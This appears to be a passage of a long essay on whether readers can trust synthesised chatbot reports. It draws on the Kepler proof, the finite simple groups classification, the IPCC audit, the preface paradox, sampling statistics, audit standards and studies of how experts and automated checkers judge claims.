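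| Part of the proof | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument, which takes the calculations as given | Book-length text | About 5 hours |
| Inequalities about distances and angles | More than 23,000, after splitting | About 5,000 processor-hours |
| List of possible networks | 18,762 networks | A few hours |
| Systems of linear conditions with no solution | 43,078 systems | About 15 hours |

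Nobody can survey all this, but a person can survey the kernel, and specialists have examined it closely. The team also met part of Lanford's demand by avoiding the computer's built-in decimal arithmetic, so its rounding could not affect the result. To guard against a possible fault in one machine, Radboud University repeated the longest calculation on other computers and got identical results, and a second proof assistant confirmed the main argument.

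The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the original proof of the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the text. Another error, a programming bug, caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two networks. None of these errors overturned the conjecture.

Hales and colleagues rewrote the proof to suit the machine, so they do not claim to have verified the 1998 version. The software shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but it leaves three checks that are small enough for a person to do. Someone has to confirm that the statement means what Kepler meant, that nobody has added an axiom, and that one statement the team translated by hand between two proof assistants matches in both. The team considers this translation the point most vulnerable to error.

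Hales led the verification of his own theorem, which would be a weakness in an ordinary review. It matters less here because the team published its files and invited readers to run the main argument themselves, which takes about forty minutes in its fastest form. Outsiders who have never used a proof assistant still depend on people who have. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026), drawing on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, says a machine-checked proof belongs to "a culture of tools, experts, and conventions".

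### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the basic components of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them all, in several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. To prove the list complete, mathematicians had to rule out every other possibility.

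Mathematicians classified the finite simple groups by dividing the possibilities into cases, which different people worked on. Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, describes the proof as a vast literature of theorems, most of them published between 1955 and 1983. Lipton (2018), in *A Dumb Group Theory Question*, says the articles fill tens of thousands of journal pages. Each author could answer for a paper, and its referees and the specialists who used it could look for mistakes, but no one person could do the same for the whole proof.

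The weakness of this arrangement is that a case may remain unfinished while everyone assumes that somebody has dealt with it. Mathematicians announced the theorem in 1983, but the analysis of one case, the "quasithin" groups, turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed it in 2004. According to Ronan, in *The Classification*, their work fills 1,200 pages in two volumes and found no new groups.

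For 21 years, people who cited the theorem were right about the groups but relied on an incomplete proof. *What is a Theorem?* (2017) proposes that people may cite a statement as a theorem exactly when the mathematical community agrees that it has a proof. By that definition, the classification could have been citable well before it was proved. Hardwig suggested that a community can know what none of its members knows alone. That fits the years after 2004 better than the years before, when the community as a whole also lacked part of the evidence.

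The gap did less damage than it might have because it was confined to quasithin groups, which Aschbacher and Smith could work on without redoing the other cases. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses other flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the overall plan was robust. An error in a result used throughout the classification would have been far more serious.

Ronan has a different worry, that an unknown group might have turned up somewhere in the work and a mathematician who did not really expect it to exist might have "proved" that it did not. More referees would not have helped much if they shared that expectation. Starting again is a better safeguard, and in the 1980s mathematicians began a project to revise the proof. Aschbacher, in a 2004 passage reproduced in the University of St Andrews' *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, called it "not an ordinary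 proof" because of its length and complexity.

### The climate panel's reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for governments. Its reports are more like a chatbot's synthesised answers than the mathematical proofs are, because they combine sources from many fields in ordinary language and often draw conclusions that no single source contains. Its 2007 report runs to almost 3,000 pages. The volume on the effects of climate change has eight chapters on regions of the world, each citing hundreds of sources.

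PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), an audit by the Dutch environment agency, describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change produced the volume being audited. Named lead authors wrote each chapter. Experts reviewed the drafts twice and governments once, with review editors acting as umpires. Governments then approved the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors attached levels of likelihood or confidence to their judgements. For example, the panel concluded that human influence had "very likely" caused the warming since the middle of the twentieth century. Readers can use these labels to see how firmly the authors hold a conclusion without examining the evidence.

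Despite all this, the volume said that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. PBL later estimated that they were losing 0.1% to 0.5% of their area a year. Even at the faster rate, they would lose only about 13% between 2007 and 2035. The volume also said that 55% of the Netherlands is below sea level. The correct figure is 26%, and another 29% is at risk of flooding from rivers.

After the press reported both errors in January 2010, the Dutch government asked PBL to investigate the regional chapters. This was awkward because PBL had supplied the sentence about the Netherlands. PBL acknowledged this in its report, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the work to guard against bias.

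PBL could not redo an assessment that had taken hundreds of people five years, so it traced each of the 32 statements about regional effects in the report's highest-level summary back through longer summaries to the chapters, and in many cases to the key literature. It invited the original authors to respond to its findings and opened a website where Dutch experts could report errors.

| What PBL examined | What it found |
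|---|---|
| The 32 summary statements | No significant errors. One minor inaccuracy: climate change would expose 90–220 million Africans to greater water stress by 2020, not 75–250 million |
| The trail behind those statements | Seven contained information that PBL could not trace well enough |
| The regional chapters | One significant error beyond the two already known |
| The choice of examples | The summary singled out harmful effects |

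The new error was a chapter's prediction that the productivity of anchovy fisheries off West Africa would fall by 50–60%. The source had given that figure for extreme winds and turbulence in the sea. An author had attached a correct number to the wrong quantity, as language models also do when they combine information from several pages.

Two of the seven statements that PBL could not trace generalised too far from the research. One extended a finding about one type of livestock to livestock in general. This resembles the imagined chatbot's step from patients under 60 to patients over 70, except that the livestock statement had named authors whom PBL could question. PBL accepted that such judgements are an essential part of an assessment and might be right even when the report didn't explain them, but it complained that readers could not follow the reasoning.

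The last row of the table concerns fairness, because a list of harmful effects can be well supported and still give too dark a picture. The report had selected these effects as the most relevant to policymakers, and governments had implicitly agreed, but PBL thought the report should have explained the choice.

PBL could give only limited assurance. Its staff were policy analysts, not experts on the effects of climate change. They did not systematically check every statement in the chapters, and they considered only evidence available by early 2007. They could therefore vouch that the report's own material supported most of the 32 statements, but not that the projections would come true.

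Martin Parry, who had co-chaired the group behind the volume, responded to the audit by describing a few "near-trivial errors" in probably 100,000 statements, according to Wild Singapore News (2010). That comparison makes the report look more accurate than the audit showed, because PBL had not checked most of those statements. Pielke (2010), in *Dutch IPCC Report Generally Useful, But Botches US Hurricanes*, found the audit considerably harsher than its press release. The panel's scientists rejected many of the alleged errors and corrected only a few, so publishing the criticisms did not settle who was right.

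### What made acceptance reasonable

Experts can accept a flawed proof, as they did Kempe's, but these cases share five features that give an outsider some reason to believe a result without surveying it.

| Condition | Example | A typical chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable parts with named owners | Papers and chapters have authors and fixed wording | No person answers for any part, and another run may produce a different text |
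| Explicit links between parts | The formal Kepler proof lists the calculations it relies on | Links connect sentences to pages, but rarely show how two findings lead to a third |
| Public access | Readers can download the Kepler proof and run it | Often only the user sees it |
| Time for challenge | The glacier error came to wide attention about three years after publication | The user may act on it within minutes |
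| Correction on record | Two published volumes fill the quasithin gap | The user may never learn that a later answer differs |

If many qualified people can examine a result, have reason to look for mistakes and have had years to do so, their failure to find a serious one is evidence that there is none. The evidence is weaker for parts that few people read, such as a sentence about glaciers deep inside a long report. When a chatbot writes a report for one person, the absence of complaints is hardly evidence, because nobody else has had a chance to complain.

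The cases also count against the premise that only someone who has checked an answer against its sources can judge it accurate. That premise implies that nobody is justified in believing the classification of finite simple groups, even now. A more plausible, weaker premise is that somebody, or a machine that people have good reason to trust, must have checked each part and how the parts fit together. The classification did not meet this condition until 2004. Most chatbot answers don't meet it either, since a reader may check a few links but usually no one checks how the answer combines its sources.

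A machine cannot fill that gap as it did for Kepler's conjecture. Flyspeck worked because the team could write every definition and step in a formal language, so a program could check that each step followed from the rules. A program cannot establish in the same way that a drug tested on people under 60 will prevent strokes in people over 70. Someone could state the assumptions formally and have a program confirm that the conclusion follows, but they would still need evidence from patients to know whether the drug works equally well at both ages.

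Even when part of an answer is formal, someone has to confirm that the formal part answers the right question. A program could have confirmed Gemini's subtraction of small-boat arrivals without detecting the extra day in the total. The auditors of the Kepler proof similarly ask whether the team formalised the right theorem.

A result can earn some trust without a formal language, as the climate reports did, but this takes a great deal of human work. Hundreds of authors spent years on the 2007 report, and PBL then spent about five months on an audit centred on 32 statements. That effort was worthwhile because governments worldwide rely on the report. A chatbot's answer usually serves one reader for one decision, so nobody else shares the work of checking it.

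Google's AI Overviews are a partial exception, because many people may see similar answers to a popular question, and journalists have found and published errors in them. A user can also bring a deep research report closer to meeting the five conditions by saving it, publishing it with a log of the run, and recording corrections as they arrive. The text would then stay fixed, giving critics time to examine it. Someone would still have to take responsibility for the report, and a user who could not judge the joining steps would have to find someone who could.

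## What checking only some of the claims can establish

A reader who cannot check a whole report can still check a few dozen claims, which can show that most of the report's claims have support. Ruling out every error is far harder. Even someone who has checked every claim may not be entitled to say that the report contains no errors.

### The preface paradox

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox. An author has researched every statement in a new book and so reasonably believes each one. But the author has written many similar books and later found errors in all of them, which is good evidence that the new book contains an error too, and the author admits this in the preface. Each of the author's beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

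The arithmetic shows how both beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, each 99% likely to be true, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is:

0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134, or about 13%

A reader can therefore be almost sure of any one claim and still be 87% sure that the report contains an error. The table gives the chance that an answer is error-free for three lengths: a typical AI Overview (13 claims), a Google deep research report (87 checkable statements) and the imagined report.

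| Chance that each claim is true | 13 claims | 87 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 1% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 88% | 42% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 92% | 82% |

For a 95% chance that all 200 claims are true, each would have to be 99.97% likely to be true, which means about one error in 3,900 claims.

Errors in real answers are not independent, because one bad source may make several claims wrong. If the 200 claims came in 20 groups of ten that were true or false together, the chance of a flawless report would rise to 82%. The average number of errors would still be two, but they would be concentrated in fewer reports. Google's overviews seem to show some of this clustering. With 89% of claims supported, about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would be fully supported if errors were independent, whereas Xu and colleagues found full support in 41.9% of all overviews. Part of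 the difference may arise because overviews vary in length, and short ones have fewer claims that could be unsupported.

### Responses to the paradox

The paradox arises from three principles that seem plausible separately:

- **Threshold:** it is rational to believe a claim if one is confident enough that it is true.
- **Conjunction:** if it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe all of them together.
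- **Consistency:** it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

*The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) traces the threshold principle to John Locke. *Closure*, a chapter in a book on conditional statements, explains how this principle conflicts with the conjunction principle. With a threshold of 95%, an author who is 99% sure of each statement may believe each one, and the conjunction principle then allows the author to believe that they are all true. But the author is only 13% sure of that, far below the threshold.

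Few philosophers give up the consistency principle. Makinson instead gave up the conjunction principle, though his later paper *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) partly rehabilitates it as a "lossy" rule. Probability theory shows how much is lost. If two claims are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that both are true is at least 98%, whether or not they are independent. For ten such claims, the chance that all are true is at least 90%, but for 100 or more it could be zero. A reader who gives up the conjunction principle may believe each claim in a report without believing that the report is free of error. People already treat encyclopaedias this way, relying on whichever entry they look up while assuming that there is a mistake somewhere.

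Other philosophers reject the threshold principle and say that a high probability is not enough to justify belief. This view is attractive for lottery tickets, where a person has only the odds to go on. Applied to chatbots, it would mean that a system's accuracy score could make a reader confident of a claim but could never entitle the reader to believe it outright. The view is less attractive for Makinson's author, who has researched every statement, because very little could justify belief if careful research doesn't.

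The errors in the author's earlier books are evidence that this one contains an error too, and an author who ignores them is overconfident. The preface is therefore more than a show of modesty. If it were only that, someone who certified a report could call all of it accurate as long as they knew of no particular mistake.

These responses differ on what a person may believe, but none changes the 13% chance that the report is flawless. If "accurate" means that every claim is true, someone who is 99% sure of each of 200 independent claims should not call the report accurate, even after reading every source. The sceptical conclusion is therefore often right about accuracy in this strict sense, but the same reasoning applies to long books by careful people. It is more useful to define "accurate" less strictly, as having few errors or having none that affects the conclusion.

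### Sixty checks out of 200

Suppose a reader numbers the 200 claims, has a computer pick 60 at random, and compares each with the page cited for it. Here an error means a claim that its cited page does not support. She finds none. If the report contains *d* errors, the chance that all of them are among the 140 claims she did not check is:

140/200 × 139/199 × 138/198 × ... (*d* fractions in all)

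The first fraction is the chance that the sample misses one error. The second is the chance that it misses another, given that it missed the first, and so on.

| Errors in the report | Chance that 60 random checks find none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 8 | 5.4% |
| 9 | 3.7% |

By convention, a result rules out a possibility at 95% confidence if that possibility would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. If there were nine or more errors, a random sample of this size would have exposed at least one of them more than 95% of the time, so the clean sample rules out nine or more, but not eight. This does not mean there is a 95% probability of eight errors or fewer, because that probability would also depend on how reliable such reports usually are.

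This is a counterexample to the premise that a person must check an answer against its sources to judge it accurate. The reader has not looked up 140 of the claims, but she has good reason to believe that at least 96% of the report's claims have support. If accuracy means a low rate of unsupported claims, she can judge the report accurate after less than a third of the work.

She is in a much worse position if one claim, if wrong, would overturn the report's conclusion and she doesn't know which claim it is. The chance that it is among the 60 she checks is 60/200, or 30%. For a 95% chance of catching it, she would have to check 0.95 × 200 = 190 claims, which at six minutes each would take 19 hours instead of six.

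A clean sample should therefore do little to calm a reader who fears such an error. If she thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of one, she should still put it at about 7% afterwards:

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%

The rule of three is a shortcut for very large collections of claims. If *n* random checks find no error, the error rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the error rate *p* that would leave a 5% chance of a clean sample. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Sixty clean checks put the rate below 5%, and 300 put it below 1%. For the 200-claim report, the rule would give a limit of ten errors, but the exact calculation gives a tighter one because the reader has checked a large share of the report.

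A company can use the rule to test a chatbot's output as a whole. If 300 claims drawn at random from a month's answers are all supported, then probably fewer than 1% of that month's claims are unsupported. But a user can infer little from this about one particular answer, which may be among the worst, and it isn't direct evidence about next month's answers if the company changes the model.

### How financial auditors handle the same limit

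Company auditors face the same problem, because they cannot examine every transaction behind a large company's accounts. An auditor following the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* aims for "reasonable assurance" that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. Reasonable assurance means a high level of assurance, but not certainty. The Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2023), keeps this definition. In *The revised statement of auditor's responsibilities* (2025), Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, has auditors tell readers that this level of assurance is "not a guarantee".

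According to IFAC, an audit cannot provide certainty because accounts contain estimates on which reasonable people differ, managers may withhold information or forge documents, and the work has to finish in a reasonable time at a reasonable cost. Still, difficulty and expense do not by themselves excuse an auditor who skips a necessary check that has no alternative. An audit is judged by whether the auditor gathered enough good evidence and drew a suitable conclusion from it, so a serious misstatement found later does not alone show that the auditor did a bad job.

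An error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence users' economic decisions, alone or together with others. The FRC's standard on materiality, *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)*, gives 5% of profit before tax as one example of a starting point for setting the limit, which would be £500,000 for a company with a profit of £10 million. The auditor then works to a lower figure, because small undetected errors can together exceed the limit, as ten errors of £60,000 would. A much smaller error may also be material if it concerns something to which users of the accounts pay special attention, such as directors' pay.

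Auditors concentrate on the areas where they most expect material errors, and often examine only a sample of the items in each. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* distinguishes sampling risk, the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a full check, from non-sampling risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as misreading the evidence. The calculation for the 200-claim report covered only sampling risk. If the reader overlooks one in five of the errors she examines, her clean sample rules out only 11 or more errors, and her chance of catching a fatal one falls from 30% to 24%. Checking all 200 claims would raise that chance only to 80%.

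Several of the rules in the FRC standard would also improve a check of a chatbot's report:

| Rule for auditors | Equivalent for a report |
|---|---|
| Define an error before starting | Decide whether a vague match with the cited page counts as support |
| Make sure that the list of items is complete | Include claims in tables and captions, and claims without links |
| If an item cannot be checked, count it as an error | Count a claim as unsupported if its link is dead and no other way of checking it works |
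| Project the errors in the sample onto the whole | Treat one error in 60 as a sign of about three in 200 |
| If errors share a feature, consider checking every item that has it | After finding one misread page, check every claim that cites it |

If 60 checks find one error, correcting it does not show that the report is clean, because the whole report could have contained up to 13 errors, and any among the 140 unchecked claims would remain. An auditor may treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare cases, and only after further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that it is not typical.

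No sample of a report's claims will reveal what the report leaves out, such as unfavourable trials of a drug, because even a complete list of its claims would not include them. To look for omissions, a reader has to start from the evidence, for example by searching a register of trials and checking which ones the report mentions.

In August 2026 the IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, proposed revising three standards related to evidence and risk, partly to support digital innovation (IAASB, 2026). People can comment until 15 December, according to the board's page *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*.

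### Checking the claims that matter most

A reader can use the auditor's approach by asking, for each claim, whether the conclusion would change if that claim were false. If the answer is yes for 20 of the 200 claims, she could use the same 60 checks to examine all 20 and a random 40 of the remaining 180.

If she has chosen correctly and makes no mistakes, she is certain to catch a fatal error, compared with a 30% chance before. But she learns slightly less about the rest of the report. If all 40 random checks are clean, she can rule out 12 or more errors among the other 180 claims, whereas 60 clean random checks let her rule out nine or more among all 200. This trade-off is worthwhile for anyone who intends to act on the conclusion.

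The plan also works if her choice is imperfect. If there is an 80% chance that the fatal claim is among the 20 she picked, and otherwise it is equally likely to be any of the other 180, her chance of catching it is:

0.8 + 0.2 × 40/180 = 84%

If the claims she checked held up, her estimate of the chance of a fatal error would then fall from 10% to about 2%. If she picked 20 claims at random instead, her chance of catching the error would fall back to 30%, because the improvement comes entirely from her judgement about which claims the conclusion depends on.

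That judgement is difficult because important claims may look like background. In the imagined answer about a blood pressure drug, the trial participants' ages might appear in a subordinate clause. For a woman of 75, they are among the most important facts, but a reader who checked only the striking figures would miss them.

The most important step may be unstated, like that answer's assumption that the drug works as well at 75 as at 55. To find it, the reader has to work out what else must be true for the conclusion to follow, which requires already understanding much of the subject. A language model could suggest key claims and missing assumptions, but the reader would then depend on the model's judgement about what matters.

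Importance also depends on the user. Under the FRC standard, auditors consider the common needs of users as a group, not the effect of an error on one person. A chatbot's answer often has only one user, so whoever checks it can ask what that user plans to do. The drug's launch date would be trivial to the woman deciding whether to take it, but might be crucial to an investor who received the same report.

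### What error rate is tolerable

Perfect accuracy is too strict a standard for most purposes, and human writing does not meet it. The best measurements of how faithfully people report their sources come from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations. In this field, a quotation is any statement for which the author cites a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words, and it is wrong if it misrepresents that source.

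An estimated 16.9% of quotations were wrong. About 8.0% contained major errors, in which the source did not support the statement at all. One author wrote that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that never mentioned the disorder. Another 7.8% contained minor errors, such as "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, where the cited work was only repeating another source. The estimates for each category come from separate sets of studies, so they do not add up exactly to the total.

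The Baethge and Jergas analysis suggests that a new study of the same kind could find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. More than three-quarters of the existing studies found a rate above 10%. The rate has not clearly improved since the 1980s. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave a higher estimate of 25.4%, but most of the apparent fall comes from a change in method. Some studies had counted references instead of quotations, and one reference may support several statements. Adjusting for this lowered the estimate from the older studies to 17.0%.

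Most of the mistakes also matter. Baethge and Jergas cite a study of psychiatric articles in which 21% of the wrong quotations were of high importance to the article's message, 74% were of intermediate importance, and 5% were negligible.

At these rates, a human-written text with 200 quotations would contain about 34 errors, 16 of them major. If a reader checks 33 random claims from a chatbot's 200-claim report and finds that the sources support all of them, the reader can rule out 16 or more unsupported claims in the report with 95% confidence. Showing that a report has fewer errors than typical medical writing therefore takes far fewer checks than showing that it has no fatal error.

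In Google's overviews, 11% of claims were unsupported, which is between the human rates for major errors and for all errors. This does not show that the overviews are about as good as medical articles, because Xu and colleagues were more lenient than researchers were in the medical studies, where they checked whether the particular source supported the statement. Medical articles also cover harder material than most trending searches do.

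A synthesised answer also depends more on its sources than an original research article does. Most of the medical studies examined articles reporting original research, where the main finding comes from the authors' own data and many quotations supply background. As Baethge and Jergas note, a wrong quotation does not automatically invalidate a paper. A synthesised answer has no data of its own, so an unsupported claim may leave its conclusion unsupported too. Review articles would be a fairer comparison, but few of the studies examined them.

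The human rate is therefore a useful benchmark, but not a level that readers should be content with. The error rate a reader can tolerate depends on what she will do with the answer and how easily she could recover from a mistake. A student looking for articles to read may lose little if one claim in ten is unsupported, because she will find out when she opens the articles. The woman deciding about a drug might accept eight errors in the history of its development, but none in the claims about its effects at her age.

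The FRC made such a choice on its own website. The regulator used an AI tool to convert its auditing standards from PDF files into web pages that are easier to use, and warns that no human has verified the result. On the sampling page, a table of factors that affect sample size breaks off into unrelated headings such as "Viability statement". The FRC can tolerate such mistakes because it directs readers to the official PDF for the correct text. The user of a synthesised answer has no official version to consult, so she would have to read the sources, which she had hoped to avoid.

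## How reliably experts and automated checkers judge claims

Sixty checks that find no errors are good evidence only if the checker would have noticed one. Chatbot audits likewise depend on how well the specialist, journalist or language model labelling the claims can spot errors. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University measured how well specialists judge claims from reports in their own fields. They also built a program to judge such claims.

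### Specialists working alone

The specialists were doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each wrote six research questions on a subject in which they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Deep research systems from OpenAI and Google and an open-source system answered the questions. Each specialist then chose the three reports they felt most confident judging. There were apparently only five specialists, since the main test set contains 15 reports.

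The researchers picked about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were central to the report's conclusion and those that a simple automated checker had marked as doubtful. The specialists judged whether published evidence supported each claim, contradicted it or left it unsettled. The researchers already knew the correct verdict for about a quarter of the claims, and hid these among the others to measure the specialists' accuracy (a known-answer test).

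Of the 143 hidden items, 23 were real claims with a clear source and a narrow meaning, such as a single statistic. The other 120 were real sentences in which the researchers had planted an error. In one, they changed the typical concentration of antibiotic resistance genes in farm soils from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In another, they swapped the names of two papers. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the main one.

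The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden test items correctly, or 60.8%. They were confident in their verdicts, and they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Because most of the hidden items were false, this score mainly reflects how often the specialists caught errors. They caught between 64 of the 120 planted errors (53%), if they judged all 23 sound claims correctly, and 87 (73%), if they got all 23 wrong. Someone who marked every hidden item as unsupported without reading it would have scored 84%. The 60.8% is therefore a poor guide to how specialists would do on a typical report, where most claims are sound.

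According to the sceptical argument, only checking an answer entitles someone to call it accurate. These specialists checked answers in subjects on which they had published and still accepted between a quarter and a half of the planted errors, so checking does not settle whether an answer is accurate.

Adding more specialists may not help much. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that a doctoral student working on one branch of language-model research was slower and less reliable when checking a report on another branch. Second annotators often deferred to the first, which increased agreement without improving accuracy. Annotators' attention also faded over long sessions.

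### Specialists ruling on disputes

The researchers then gave the specialists an easier task. In each of three further rounds, a program checked the same claims and gave written verdicts with reasons. Where a verdict differed from the existing one, the specialist decided which had the better evidence. The researchers did not reveal how good each program was and warned that both the programs' and the specialists' verdicts contained mistakes.

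| Round | What the specialists did | Hidden items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judged the claims alone | 60.8% |
| 1 | Ruled on verdicts from SmolAgents, a general research program running on GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | Ruled on verdicts from DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, running on GPT-4.1 | About 86% |
| 3 | Ruled on verdicts from DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The published percentages for Round 1 convert into the following numbers of hidden items:

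| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist right at first | 64 | 23 |
| Specialist wrong at first | 40 | 16 |

The specialist and the program disagreed on 63 items, and the specialists' final verdict was correct on 51 of them (81%). They accepted the program's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and rejected it in 19 of the 23 where it was wrong. Always siding with the program would have been correct on only 40 items. The specialists were evidently weighing the reasons, and they were better at judging evidence that a program had presented than at finding it themselves.

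The 16 items that the specialist and the program both got wrong stayed wrong, because items get a ruling only when verdicts differ. This weakness in the procedure means that a shared error will remain until another program produces a different verdict.

It is unclear how much of the rise to 90.9% came from the programs. The specialists returned to the same claims over several rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time and growing familiarity with the reports. No comparison group rechecked the claims without a program's help. The researchers tested whether a few unusual reports could explain the gain between the last two rounds and found this unlikely. But with so few specialists, the figures could be quite different for another group. The study also provides little evidence about errors unlike the planted ones.

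The finished benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, gives a verdict and the reasons for it on each of 944 claims from 20 reports in six fields. Experts spent more than 400 hours on it in total, or about 25 minutes a claim over all the rounds. At that rate, checking a report with 200 claims would take about 85 hours, four times as long as reading 200 web pages. In the main test set, 27.0% of the claims that the researchers had not altered lacked support. The error rate for whole reports is probably lower, because the researchers chose risky claims.

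### Journalists judging news answers

A much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), used journalists as judges. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025 they put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Then 271 journalists judged the 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

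The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. In the BBC's part of the data, the share of answers with a significant issue was 37%, down from 51% in a similar test the BBC had run on its own earlier.

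Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three chatbots combined. Although it ranked last on sourcing, it had the lowest rate of significant factual inaccuracies, at 14%, compared with 16–20% for the others. These inaccuracy rates exclude misquotations, which the journalists rated separately.

The study's description of its methods mentions no hidden items with known answers, so there is no way to tell how many errors the journalists missed. Teams at each broadcaster reviewed every significant issue a journalist reported to confirm there was clear evidence for it, but the description mentions no similar review of answers the journalists approved. Such a process removes false alarms but leaves missed errors in place, which would make the 45% figure too low.

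The 45% figure might also be too high. The judges worked for news organisations, and the EBU complains in the same report that chatbots draw audiences away from publishers, so the judges may have been strict about what counts as significant. They chose "don't know" on factual accuracy for only 1.5% of answers, but the specialists in the DeepFact study were also confident. Still, many of the news questions, such as where Elon Musk comes from, were far easier to check than claims from a doctoral student's field.

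The chatbots have changed a good deal since June 2025. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another round.

### How an automated checker works

An automated checker is a program, usually itself a language model, that judges whether claims are true or supported. One claim in DeepFact-Bench illustrates the work. A report said that a 2024 trial called PILLAR had found that 75% of American participants preferred a long-acting injection to daily pills for preventing HIV, and cited a press release from the drug's maker. DeepFact-Eval would process such a claim in five steps:

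1. Isolate the claim. Some checkers split each sentence into atomic claims. DeepFact-Eval keeps the sentence whole and reads the rest of the report for context, for example to establish which injection it means. If any part of the sentence lacks support, the whole sentence fails.
2. Search. The program writes up to five queries at a time, perhaps on the trial, the drug and patients' preferences, and sends them to Google.
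3. Read. A smaller model summarises each page. The program then puts follow-up questions to the page about details the summary may have lost, such as which study the 75% came from.
4. Decide. If the evidence is too thin, the program can search once more. Otherwise it labels the claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive.
5. Give reasons. The program writes a short justification based on the pages it found.

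The human verdict on this claim was "contradicted", because the press release did not mention PILLAR or the 75% and because a public register listed the trial as due to finish in December 2025. The second reason is weaker, since a trial can publish interim results before it ends, and a reader can notice this only because the verdict came with reasons.

Errors can occur at any step. One report wrongly said that Natural Questions, a set of questions for testing AI systems, requires a system to combine facts from several documents. DeepFact-Eval confirmed the rest of the sentence and missed this error. In another case, it accepted a claim that earlier researchers had proposed a special model for scoring long texts, because it found a paper that said so. The earlier researchers had used existing models. To catch the error, the program would have had to open their paper instead of relying on someone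 else's description of it.

### Cited pages or the wider literature

Checkers also differ in which sources they consult. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared each claim only with the source cited for it, so a person can confirm any one verdict by reading a single page. They gave 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. On 100 questions, the sources fully supported 71% of OpenAI's claims and 55% of Gemini's (counting a claim with two sources twice).

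This method cannot test uncited claims or show that a cited source is wrong, so Wang et al. and Huang et al. built checkers that search for their own evidence. But these checkers have to choose between sources that disagree, and they may find nothing because of a bad query. They may also find many copies of the page that misled the chatbot.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods. Its system compares pairs of reports and checks only claims that could affect the comparison, starting with the cited links and adding a limited search if necessary. One company's model checks the claims and another company's model does the scoring. The system's choice matched people's preferences for 69 of 80 pairs. That is a good result for predicting readers' preferences, but readers may prefer a report that contains false claims.

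Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on the 621 claims in their main test set. They counted contradicted and inconclusive claims together as unsupported.

| Checker | Verdicts that were correct | Supported claims it passed | Passed claims that had support |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 67.7% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
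| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

Judging from these scores, about 61% of the claims had support, so a checker that approved everything would have been right about 61% of the time. The first four checkers did worse. They look for short passages that match a claim, but claims in research reports seldom match a single passage, so these checkers rejected many supported claims. GPT-Researcher, a report-writing program that the researchers adapted for checking, passed nearly every supported claim but caught only about 22% of the unsupported ones. DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-5, caught about 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 8% of the supported ones.

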